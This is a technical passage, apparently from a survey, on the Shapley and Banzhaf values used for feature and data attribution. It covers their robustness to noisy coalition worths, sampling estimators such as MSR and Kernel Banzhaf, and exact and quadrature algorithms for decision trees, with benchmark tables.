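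$$\text{Safe}(\tau) = \min_{\substack{v,\,i,\,j:\\ D_s \ge \tau \text{ for all } s}} \;\; \min_{\hat v:\; \phi_i(\hat v) \le \phi_j(\hat v)} \lVert \hat v - v \rVert$$

To compute it, write $\pi_s = p_s + p_{s+1}$ for the weight of each coalition of $s$ other features in the comparison of $i$ and $j$. An error $e(S)$ in each worth changes the difference between the two scores by

$$\sum_{T \not\ni i,j} \pi_{|T|}\big[e(T \cup \{i\}) - e(T \cup \{j\})\big]$$

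By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a disturbance of a given length changes this sum most when each error is proportional to the weight on its coalition. The change is then the length times $\sqrt{2\sum_s \binom{n-2}{s}\pi_s^2}$. The difference to overcome is at least $\tau$, since the weights $\pi_{|T|}$ sum to 1 and no $D_s$ is below $\tau$. It is exactly $\tau$ if every $D_s$ equals $\tau$. Hence

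$$\text{Safe}(\tau) = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\sum_{s=0}^{n-2} \binom{n-2}{s}\pi_s^2}}$$

The comparison involves $2^{n-2}$ coalitions $T$. Weights that sum to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, as they are for the Banzhaf value. This proves Wang and Jia's theorem that no semi-value has a larger safety margin than the Banzhaf value.

The margins in the paper are too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because the proof counts the coalitions with $i$ but not those with $j$. The error is easiest to see for leave-one-out, which compares only the full set without $j$ and the full set without $i$. Lowering the worth of the first by $\tau/2$ and raising that of the second by $\tau/2$ closes a gap of $\tau$. This disturbance has length $\tau/\sqrt2$, but the paper gives a margin of $\tau$. The factor is the same for every semi-value, so the theorem still holds. With 12 features, the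 corrected margins are $22.6\tau$ for the Banzhaf value, $5.2\tau$ for the Shapley value and $0.7\tau$ for leave-one-out.

For a fixed number of features, other weights can tie with the Banzhaf value. With four features, the coalition weights 1/4, 0, 1/4 and 0 also make every $\pi_s$ equal to 1/4. Wang and Jia exclude such weights because nothing justifies treating odd and even coalition sizes differently. The consistency condition also rules them out, since with four or more features the only probability measure that makes all the $\pi_s$ equal has all its mass at 1/2.

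A more serious limitation is that the margin covers only pairs that all semi-values rank the same way, because every $D_s$ must be positive. In the four-feature example, A and C are distinguishable at $\tau = 2$, but A and B are not distinguishable at any $\tau$, because $D_1$ is −4. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the one pair that the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank differently.

### Independent errors of equal variance

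The sum of squared weights also determines the effect of random errors. If the errors in the worths are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated difference between two scores has variance

$$2\sigma^2 \sum_{s=0}^{n-2} \binom{n-2}{s}\pi_s^2$$

In units of $\sigma^2$, this gives:

| Features | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley divided by Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
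| 12 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.0020 | 19 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.0000076 | about 1,500 |

With 12 features, the Shapley value gives 1/11 of the weight to comparing $i$ alone with $j$ alone, and another 1/11 to comparing them with all ten other features present. These two comparisons produce 88% of the error variance. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 comparisons, so most of the error averages out. These figures assume that the program evaluates every coalition. Sampling coalitions adds a separate error.

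They also assume one stored value per coalition. If the program re-evaluates a coalition each time it needs the value, the variance for the Shapley value with four features rises from 0.56 to 0.67, because worths that should cancel no longer do. The variance for the Banzhaf value stays at 0.50.

A smaller variance does not by itself make an order more reliable, because changing the weights also changes the true difference. In the example of A and B, suppose the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Under the Shapley value, A leads by 0.67 and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.75, so the noisy scores put A first 81% of the time. Under the Banzhaf value, B leads by 0.5 and the standard deviation is smaller, at 0.71, but the noisy scores put B first only 76% of the time.

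The effect can be much larger with 12 features. Suppose two features differ by $d$ when each is alone and are otherwise interchangeable. The true difference is $d/11$ under the Shapley value and $d/1024$ under the Banzhaf value. Relative to the noise, the Shapley difference is 21 times larger. If the two features instead differ by the same amount at every size, both semi-values give the same difference, but the Banzhaf difference is 4.4 times larger relative to the noise. For any pair, the weights least vulnerable to noise are proportional to the differences $D_s$.

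In images, these differences can vary with coalition size. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) points out that a feature may support the predicted class when little of the image is visible but become unhelpful or harmful as more appears. Shifting weight between small and large coalitions then changes both what the score measures and how noisy it is.

### Results on training examples

Wang and Jia tested their theory on data valuation, where the worth of a set of training examples is the accuracy of a model trained on it. They trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 images with five different random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

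The benefit for practical tasks was less consistent. When Wang and Jia used the scores to decide how often to train on each example, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 datasets. When they used the lowest scores to find mislabelled examples, it was best on only 6 of the 13.

Li and Yu then compared the Banzhaf value with the other weighted Banzhaf values and found that it often wasn't the most stable. Their tables cover 20 classification datasets, with 1,000 training examples each, or 2,000 for two image datasets. They used logistic regression for most datasets and a small neural network for the images. For each semi-value, they computed the rankings under ten random seeds and averaged the rank correlation over all 45 pairs of runs. The inclusion probability $t = 1/2$ was the most stable on only one dataset, called letter. The best $t$ was below 1/2 on 16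 datasets and above it on three. Four of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Most stable $t$ | Rank correlation at that $t$ | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 |

The Banzhaf value was more stable than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets. However, Li and Yu estimated the two values with different sampling methods, so the low Shapley figures reflect both sampling error and the randomness of training.

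Their explanation for the varying $t$ is that the errors are neither equal in size nor independent. In their model, called Kronecker noise, each player has two random numbers, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. The error in $v(S)$ is the product of the numbers that apply to $S$, one from each player. If the "present" numbers have variance $a$, the "absent" numbers have variance $b$, and a player's two numbers have covariance $c$, smaller than both, then the most robust inclusion probability is

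$$t^* = \frac{b - c}{a + b - 2c}$$

"Most robust" here means that the scores have the smallest possible worst-case entropy, which amounts to minimising the determinant of their covariance matrix, roughly the volume over which the scores scatter. With more than three players, no other semi-value does as well.

The argument from squared weights gives the same formula when $c = 0$. The errors of different coalitions are then uncorrelated, and each additional player multiplies the error variance by $a/b$. The variance of a difference is smallest when each coalition's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance, so each additional player must multiply the weight by $b/a$. In a weighted Banzhaf value this factor is $t/(1-t)$, so $t = b/(a+b)$. If the errors grow with coalition size, small coalitions should count for more. Equal variances give $t = 1/2$, which agrees with Wang and Jia's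 theorem.

Li and Yu checked the formula on games with ten training examples, small enough to compute exactly. The predicted $t$ worked well with artificial Kronecker noise. For two datasets, they also fitted the noise model to the randomness of real training, which gave $t$ values of 0.526 and 0.534. These values produced the most consistent rankings, but both are so close to 1/2 that the test hardly distinguishes the new theory from the argument for the plain Banzhaf value.

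The study of 20 datasets tested 21 values of $t$ and reported the best one afterwards, without trying to predict it. The results show that a better $t$ often exists, but not how to find it in advance. Picking the best of 21 also makes the winner look slightly better than it is, though this can't explain a difference as large as the one on the gas dataset.

The most stable ranking is not necessarily a good one. Ranking features by column number, for example, would be perfectly stable but would show nothing about their importance. Li and Yu flipped the labels of 20% of the examples and tested how well low scores identified them. On 2dplanes, the Banzhaf value was far more stable than the Shapley value but detected the flipped labels less well. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.346, compared with 0.412 for the Shapley value. Detection on that dataset was best at $t = 0.05$,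 while the ranking was most stable at $t = 0.80$.

### From training examples to features

Both studies score training examples, not input features. The formulas for the safety margin and the variance still apply to features because they hold for any game. The size and pattern of the errors do not carry over, nor do the true differences between players. Retraining a model for each subset of features comes closest to the studies' setting, because the randomness again comes from training.

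Errors from sampled replacements behave differently. Suppose a model adds up 12 independent features whose contributions vary equally across the data, and the program draws new inputs for every coalition. The error variance of each coalition's worth is then proportional to the number of hidden features. Because small coalitions have larger errors, the weights that minimise the variance of the difference between two scores favour large coalitions. However, they reduce that variance by only 8% compared with the Banzhaf value, while the Shapley variance is still 19 times the Banzhaf variance. Every semi-value has the same true scores in an additive model, so the Banzhaf order is more reliable in this case.

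This advantage disappears if the program uses the same sampled inputs for all coalitions, because weights can average out only errors that differ between coalitions. With shared inputs, each feature's marginal contribution has the same error for every coalition, so all semi-values return the same scores with the same errors.

Systematic errors need separate tests. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, again scored training examples, but changed the performance measure from accuracy to F1 instead of adding random noise. Banzhaf rankings were more stable than Shapley rankings on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, Pol, the correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings was 0.40 for the Banzhaf value and 0.67 for the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value's even weighting does not guarantee a stable order when many worths shift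 together, as they may with a poor surrogate.

There is little direct evidence on features. Wang and Jia support their theorem by citing the tree experiments of Karczmarz and colleagues, in which the Banzhaf value was less affected by low numerical precision. But the worths in those experiments were exact, and the errors arose while the program was computing the scores from them. Liu and colleagues added random noise to $v$ on eight tabular datasets, but they compared ways of estimating the Banzhaf value and did not include the Shapley value. The 2025 work on language models covers random outputs, but only for Shapley values, their approximations and leave-one-out.

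No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings of input features under the same errors in $v$. Such a study would need to measure how often each ranking changes between runs and how well each scores on insertion or deletion tests with the exact worths, because a stable ranking can still be poor.

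## Computing and estimating semi-values

For an arbitrary model, the exact Shapley and Banzhaf values depend on the worths of all $2^n$ coalitions. A program has to evaluate about a million coalitions for 20 features and about a billion for 30, which takes twelve days at a millisecond each. The choice of weights hardly affects the running time, because once a program has stored the worths, it can compute any semi-value with simple arithmetic. For models with more features, one can estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. For decision trees, some algorithms compute exact scores without listing the coalitions.

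### Reusing each coalition for every feature

The most direct way to estimate feature $i$'s score is to draw coalitions $S$ of the other features with probability $p_{|S|}$ and average the marginal contributions. Each draw takes two evaluations and is used for only one feature's score, so $m$ evaluations give each of the $n$ features $m/(2n)$ marginal contributions. The Shapley value can be estimated with fewer evaluations by adding the features one at a time in a random order, which gives a marginal contribution for every feature after $n+1$ evaluations. The widely used Permutation SHAP works this way.

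Wang and Jia's maximum sample reuse (MSR) uses every evaluation to estimate the value of every feature. It is simplest for the Banzhaf value, which is the average worth of coalitions that contain feature $i$ minus the average worth of those that don't. MSR draws coalitions uniformly at random and computes this difference from the sample.

Suppose we make 80 evaluations in the four-feature example. Sampling marginal contributions directly gives ten for A, and their average has a standard error of 0.93. With MSR, about 40 of the 80 coalitions contain A and 40 do not, and the standard error is 0.81. The improvement is small because worths vary more than marginal contributions do.

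In an additive game, MSR is the worse method. If each feature $j$ always adds $c_j$, a single marginal contribution gives the exact score. The MSR estimate for feature $i$ still has variance

$$\frac1m \sum_{j \ne i} c_j^2$$

because the other features are not equally common in the sampled coalitions with $i$ and in those without it. We can measure the overall error by the squared distance between the estimated and true scores, divided by the squared length of the true score vector. For MSR in an additive game, this relative squared error averages $(n-1)/m$, or nearly 0.05 when $m = 20n$. Liu and colleagues measured almost the same error on real models with this budget. Their median for MSR lies between 0.037 and 0.055 on all eight datasets.

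### Kernel Banzhaf

Regression avoids most of this error because it adjusts for which other features happen to be present. The Banzhaf values are the slopes of the best linear fit to all the worths, and Kernel Banzhaf computes the same fit on a sample:

1. Draw $m/2$ coalitions uniformly.
2. Add the complement of each, the coalition of all the features it leaves out.
3. Evaluate the $m$ worths.
4. Find the scores $x_i$ that best predict them by least squares, where each feature contributes $+x_i/2$ if it is present and $-x_i/2$ if it is absent.

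The last step takes on the order of $mn^2$ operations, usually much less work than evaluating the model.

Each coalition and its complement together give one equation for the scores:

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i - \sum_{i \notin S} x_i = v(S) - v(N \setminus S)$$

If no dividend involves more than two features, the Banzhaf values satisfy every such equation exactly, so $n$ independent equations are enough to recover them. Dividends that involve three or more features cause sampling error. In the four-feature example, pairing each single feature with the other three gives scores of 6.5 for A, 3.5 for B, and 4 each for C and D. The four remaining pairs give 3, 7, 1 and 1. All eight pairs together give the correct values of 4.75, 5.25, 2.5 and 2.5. A program that draws half of the coalitions can therefore rank either A or B first, depending on which half it draws.

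Liu and colleagues also prove an error bound. For a failure probability $\delta$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a number of evaluations on the order of $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\delta\varepsilon)$ ensures, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

$$\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the vector of estimates and $\gamma$ is the sum of squares that the full fit leaves unexplained, divided by the sum it explains. The corresponding bounds for the other two estimators limit the squared error to $\varepsilon$ times the largest squared worth, with on the order of $n\log(n/\delta)/\varepsilon$ evaluations for MSR and $n^2\log(n/\delta)/\varepsilon$ for marginal contributions.

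The fit has no intercept, so the average worth counts as error in $\gamma$. The median $\gamma$ of around 100 in the experiments therefore overstates how poor the fit was. In the four-feature example, $\gamma$ falls from 2.04 to 0.20 if we first subtract the average worth. The average worth cancels within each pair and doesn't affect the estimates, so the bound is looser than necessary.

The measured errors are far smaller than those of the other two methods. With $m = 20n$, the median relative squared errors over 50 runs were:

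| Dataset | Features | Marginal contributions | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

These are tree models, for which an exact algorithm computes the true Banzhaf values. Neural networks on the smaller datasets gave similar results. Kernel Banzhaf also ranked the top fifth of the features most accurately, especially on the datasets with many features.

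The advantage shrinks when the evaluations are noisy. In the noise test of Liu and colleagues, Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise, but MSR caught up as the noise increased, and marginal contributions did worst at every noise level. If the errors in the worths are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, they add about $4\sigma^2/m$ to the variance of each score under both Kernel Banzhaf and MSR. With marginal contributions they add $4n\sigma^2/m$, because each feature has only $m/(2n)$ differences to average. MSR catches up because regression reduces the error from sampling coalitions, which is most of the error at low noise, but cannot remove the errors in the worths, which dominate at high noise.

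### One sample for all weights

Li and Yu's *One sample fits all* (2024) extends sample reuse to every set of size weights at once. A size-class average is a difference between two averages of worths:

$$\Delta_s(i) = \text{average of } v \text{ over } \{|S| = s+1,\ i \in S\} \;-\; \text{average of } v \text{ over } \{|S| = s,\ i \notin S\}$$

In the four-feature example, the average worths of coalitions that contain A are 3, 5.33, 10.33 and 12 for sizes 1 to 4, and those of coalitions without A are 0, 0, 5.33 and 8 for sizes 0 to 3. None of these averages depends on the weights, so a program can estimate them from one sample, sorted by size and by whether the coalition contains $i$, and then combine them into any semi-value. The disadvantages are that the $m$ sampled coalitions have to cover all the sizes, and that the averages are taken over worths, which vary more than marginal contributions.

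Regression is harder to extend. Liu and colleagues generalise their method to all size weights, but the error bound gains a factor that depends on how much the coalition weights $p_s$ change from one size to the next. By their formula, this factor is 1 for the Banzhaf value and nearly 5,000 for the Shapley value with 20 features. Regression methods designed for the Shapley value avoid the problem by using efficiency to fix the sum of the scores. Kernel SHAP solves the constrained fit of Charnes and colleagues on a sample of coalitions. Leverage SHAP improves on it by sampling coalitions according to how much they can influence the fit.

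Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use regression in a way that works for any size weights. They first fit a simpler function $f$ to the sampled worths, choosing a type of function whose scores are cheap to compute exactly. They then estimate the scores of the remainder, $v - f$, and add the two:

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \frac1m \sum_{S} \big[v(S) - f(S)\big]\,\frac{a_i(S)}{P(S)}$$

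The sum is over the sampled coalitions, $P(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, and $a_i(S)$ is the coefficient of $v(S)$ in the score, which is $p_{|S|-1}$ if $S$ contains $i$ and $-p_{|S|}$ otherwise. The two parts can be added because the score is linear. With $f = 0$, the formula is MSR for general weights. The better $f$ fits, the smaller the terms in the sum and the lower the variance.

Using the same coalitions to fit $f$ and to correct it biases the estimate, because $f$ fits those coalitions better than the rest. The method therefore splits the sample into $k$ parts, uses each part to correct a function fitted to the other parts, and averages the results. Witter and colleagues prove that $m \ge k^2 n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ evaluations keep the squared error below $\varepsilon$ times a weighted sum of the squared residuals, with probability $1-\delta$. This guarantee is weak at realistic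 budgets. Their experiments mostly use $k = 10$ and $m = 40n$, which gives $\varepsilon = 50$ at a 5% failure probability.

The measured errors are much better than the bound suggests. The table shows mean relative squared errors at $m = 40n$ on datasets with at least 30 features, for the Shapley value, for two weighted Banzhaf values, and averaged over twelve semi-values:

| Method | Shapley | $t = 0.6$ | $t = 0.9$ | Average of twelve |
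|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted with boosted trees | 0.00009 | 0.00008 | 0.0004 | 0.00015 |
| Adjusted with a linear function | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Marginal contributions, as in WeightedSHAP | 0.0027 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| One sample fits all | 0.060 | 0.093 | 1.66 | 0.46 |

Giving every feature a score of 0 would produce an error of 1, so judged by its mean error, the last method is useless at $t = 0.9$. A few bad cases account for much of that mean, since the median is 0.11. One likely cause is that the semi-value at $t = 0.9$ relies on large coalitions, and any given feature is missing from only about a tenth of them. The comparison also treats each semi-value separately, so it doesn't account for the method's ability to estimate all twelve from the same evaluations.

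The paper's headline figure, an error 390 times lower than the best earlier method's, comes from the last column. It probably overstates the improvement to expect in other settings, because the models explained in this table are random forests, which boosted trees are well suited to imitate. For datasets with fewer than 30 features, the models are neural networks, and the results are more mixed. On the Adult income data, the tree-adjusted Shapley estimates had an error of 0.000017, compared with 0.00054 for Leverage SHAP, but Leverage SHAP did slightly better on the Real Estate data. Tree adjustment also needs enough evaluations to learn from, and Kernel SHAP was more accurate with small samples.

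### One leaf of a decision tree

Under the path-dependent rule for removing features, the worth of a coalition is a sum over the leaves of the tree, so we can score each leaf separately and add the results. Suppose a share $c_j$ of the training points passes the tests on feature $j$ along the path to a leaf. The leaf constant $R$ is the leaf's value multiplied by all these shares, and it equals the leaf's contribution when every feature is hidden. Revealing feature $j$ multiplies this contribution by $q_j = 1/c_j$ if the input passes the tests on $j$, and by 0 if it fails any of them.

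If $j$ is present with probability $t$, the expected multiplier is $1 - t + tq_j = 1 + (q_j - 1)t$. The features join independently, so the expected contribution of the leaf is a product of such factors. Feature $i$ therefore gets from this leaf a score of

$$R\,(q_i - 1)\prod_{j \ne i}\big(1 + (q_j - 1)t\big)$$

where the product runs over the other features on the path. Features that the path doesn't test get 0.

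Take a leaf with value 8 whose path tests three features, each passed by half of the training points. Then $R = 1$, every $q_j$ is 2 and every factor is $1 + t$. If the input passes all the tests, each feature scores $(1+t)^2$. The Banzhaf value is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and the Shapley value is

$$\int_0^1 (1+t)^2\,dt = \frac73 \approx 2.33$$

The three Shapley values sum to 7, which is the leaf's full value of 8 minus the 1 it contributes when all features are hidden. If the input instead fails the test on one feature, that feature's factor becomes $1 - t$. Its Banzhaf value is then −2.25 and its Shapley value −2.33, while the other two features each have a Banzhaf value of 0.75 and a Shapley value of 0.67.

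### One number per node, or a vector

To compute Banzhaf values, a program sets $t = 1/2$ and traverses the tree. On the way down, it keeps a running product of the factors for each test. If the path tests a feature again, the program replaces that feature's old factor with the new one. On the way up, it sums the numbers from the leaves below each node. To score the feature tested just above a node, it divides the node's sum by that feature's factor and multiplies by $q_i - 1$. Each node takes a constant amount of work.

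The Shapley value depends on the whole curve rather than its height at one point, so earlier algorithms store a vector with one entry for each possible number of features present. In the example, they use the three coefficients of $(1+t)^2 = 1 + 2t + t^2$, which give $1 + 2/2 + 1/3 = 7/3$. Both the length of the vector and the work of adding or removing a feature grow with the depth of the tree.

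For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and depth $D$, TreeSHAP, the original algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, takes $O(TLD^2)$ time. At each leaf, it removes up to $D$ features, one at a time, from a vector of up to $D+1$ entries. Karczmarz and colleagues reduced this to $O(TLD)$ by first adding the vectors of all the relevant leaves below a node, then removing the feature once from the sum. Vectors of different lengths can't be added, so their algorithm pads the shorter paths with idle features, which do not change the Shapley value. The same approach takes only $O(TL)$ for the Banzhaf value, which is asymptotically optimal because reading the trees takes that long.

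They timed their programs and the SHAP software package on a single processor thread:

| Model | Banzhaf, $O(TL)$ | Shapley, $O(TLD)$ | Shapley, $O(TLD^2)$, own code | Shapley, SHAP package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, single tree | 0.41 s | 0.42 s | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| NHANES, single tree | 3.6 s | 35 s | 46 s | 43 s |
| Health insurance, single tree | 4 min 55 s | 23 min | 35 min | 31 min |
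| Flight delays, boosted trees | 13 min | 1 h 47 min | 48 min | 1 h 50 min |
| Flight delays, single tree | 14 min | 5 h 23 min | 5 h 40 min | 5 h 9 min |

The Banzhaf program was 21 times as fast as the best Shapley program on the deepest tree, but no faster on the small Boston tree. Improving the running-time bound for the Shapley value made less difference. On the boosted flight model, the $O(TLD)$ program took more than twice as long as one with a worse bound. Most paths may be shorter than the depth limit of 100, and the $O(TLD)$ algorithm does more work at each step. On dense synthetic trees, it overtook the older algorithm at a depth of about 20.

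### Numerical errors in deep trees

Karczmarz and colleagues also tested accuracy on a synthetic tree in which only the feature at the root matters, so every other feature should score exactly 0. The errors in their Shapley programs and in the SHAP package grew exponentially with depth and dominated the results at a depth of about 50. The Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. Even on the boosted NHANES model, whose trees have a depth of only 4, different Shapley programs ranked the top ten features differently.

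These errors come from the vectors, not from the Shapley value itself. Removing a feature from a vector means subtracting large, nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. Linear TreeShap, a later $O(TLD)$ algorithm by Yu and colleagues, represents each polynomial by its values at several points, then inverts a matrix to recover the weighted sum of the polynomial's coefficients. Li and colleagues show that the matrix's condition number, which bounds how much the inversion can magnify errors, is already above 100,000 at depth 20.

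Their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, doesn't need the coefficients. It computes weighted Banzhaf values at a few inclusion probabilities $t$ and averages them with positive weights. The average is exact because a score is a polynomial in $t$ and the Gauss–Legendre rule gives the right probabilities and weights. A path with $d$ different features needs $d/2$ probabilities, rounded up. The three-feature leaf needs two, $t \approx 0.211$ and $t \approx 0.789$. Each feature scores 1.467 at the first and 3.199 at the second, and the average of these scores is the Shapley value, 2.333.

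Each weighted Banzhaf value takes $O(L)$ time per tree, so the whole calculation takes $O(LD)$, which is asymptotically no slower than the unstable methods. With other points and weights, the same method also computes Beta Shapley values with integer parameters. Li and colleagues report that the error of Linear TreeShap can be up to $10^{15}$ times that of TreeGrad-Shap. Standard double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so an increase this large can make almost all of them wrong.

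### Eight points for every tree

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the same averaging but fixes the number of points at eight, whatever the depth. This reduces the running time to $O(TL)$, the same order as for the Banzhaf value. The result is exact if no path tests more than 16 different features, and approximate otherwise.

The approximation was very accurate in their tests. The hardest model, trained on Fashion-MNIST images, has trees up to 52 levels deep with up to 48 different features on a path. When they varied the depth limit and checked whether the scores had the correct sum, the original TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32, while the new method stayed accurate. Six points gave acceptable accuracy, and using more than eight brought no visible improvement. In a separate comparison, the scores from eight points differed from those of TreeGrad-Shap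 by at most $1.86 \times 10^{-11}$, even on this model.

Eight points are not enough for every tree. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a leaf of value 1 requires 48 features to pass tests that almost no training points pass. Each feature's score is then close to $t^{47}$, whose average over the interval is 0.0208. The eight-point rule gives 0.0204, which is 2% too low, because almost all of the area under this curve lies near $t = 1$, where the rule has few points. Using more points reduces the error and takes only modestly more computation.

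The speed tests covered 12 ensembles built with XGBoost, a library for boosted trees. For 1,000 predictions on a CPU, the new method took between 9% and 94% of TreeSHAP's time, with a median speed-up of 3.8 times. On the largest Fashion-MNIST model, which has 10,000 trees, it took 5.6 seconds, compared with 51.8 for TreeSHAP. On the deep model, it cut the time from 8.3 seconds to 0.78, and to 0.37 on a GPU. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, XGBoost has accepted the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0, and the SHAP package will then use it automatically for XGBoost models.

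The speed-up over TreeGrad-Shap was between 2.2 and 2.7 times, with both methods written in Python. It hardly depended on whether TreeGrad-Shap needed 3 points or 26, so most of it must come from how the program handles the points rather than from using fewer of them.

### Whether the Banzhaf value is still cheaper

For trees, accuracy is now a much weaker reason to prefer the Banzhaf value to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value was more accurate than the Shapley values computed by the programs of 2021, but a program that computes Shapley values by averaging weighted Banzhaf values is about as accurate as one that computes a single Banzhaf value. Karczmarz and colleagues' comparison of rankings on deep trees could now be repeated with accurate Shapley scores to separate the effect of the weights from that of rounding.

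Some of the speed advantage remains, since eight points take up to eight times as much arithmetic as one, but the gap no longer grows with depth. The gap may be smaller in practice because an ordinary processor can handle four of the points in one instruction. Wettenstein and colleagues did not time their method against a Banzhaf algorithm, so how much smaller is unknown. All of these comparisons use the path-dependent rule. Karczmarz and colleagues give the same bound, $O(TRL)$, for both values when the program instead fills in hidden features from $R$ reference inputs.

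For models without a tree structure, the Banzhaf value is somewhat easier to estimate than the Shapley value. In experiments by Witter and colleagues, the mean error with linear adjustment was 0.00015 for the Banzhaf value and 0.00032 for the Shapley value. With tree adjustment, it was 0.00006 for the Banzhaf value and 0.00009 for the Shapley value.

Noise makes a similar difference if every evaluation has a fresh, independent error. Witter and colleagues recommend drawing each coalition with a probability suited to the weights. If $f$ fits the true worths perfectly, so that only noise remains, the variance of a score with this sampling is

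$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\Bigg(\sum_{S \subseteq N} \sqrt{p_{|S|}^2\Big(1 - \frac{|S|}{n}\Big) + p_{|S|-1}^2\,\frac{|S|}{n}}\,\Bigg)^2$$

The sum is 2 for the Banzhaf value, which again gives $4\sigma^2/m$. For the Shapley value it is 2.59 with 20 features and approaches $\pi$ as features are added. The Shapley variance is therefore 1.7 times the Banzhaf variance with 20 features, and at most 2.5 times with any number of features.

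This is far below the factor of about 1,500 that applies with 20 features when a program evaluates every coalition once. A sampling program can repeatedly evaluate the few very small and very large coalitions that contribute most of the Shapley value's error, until their noise averages out.
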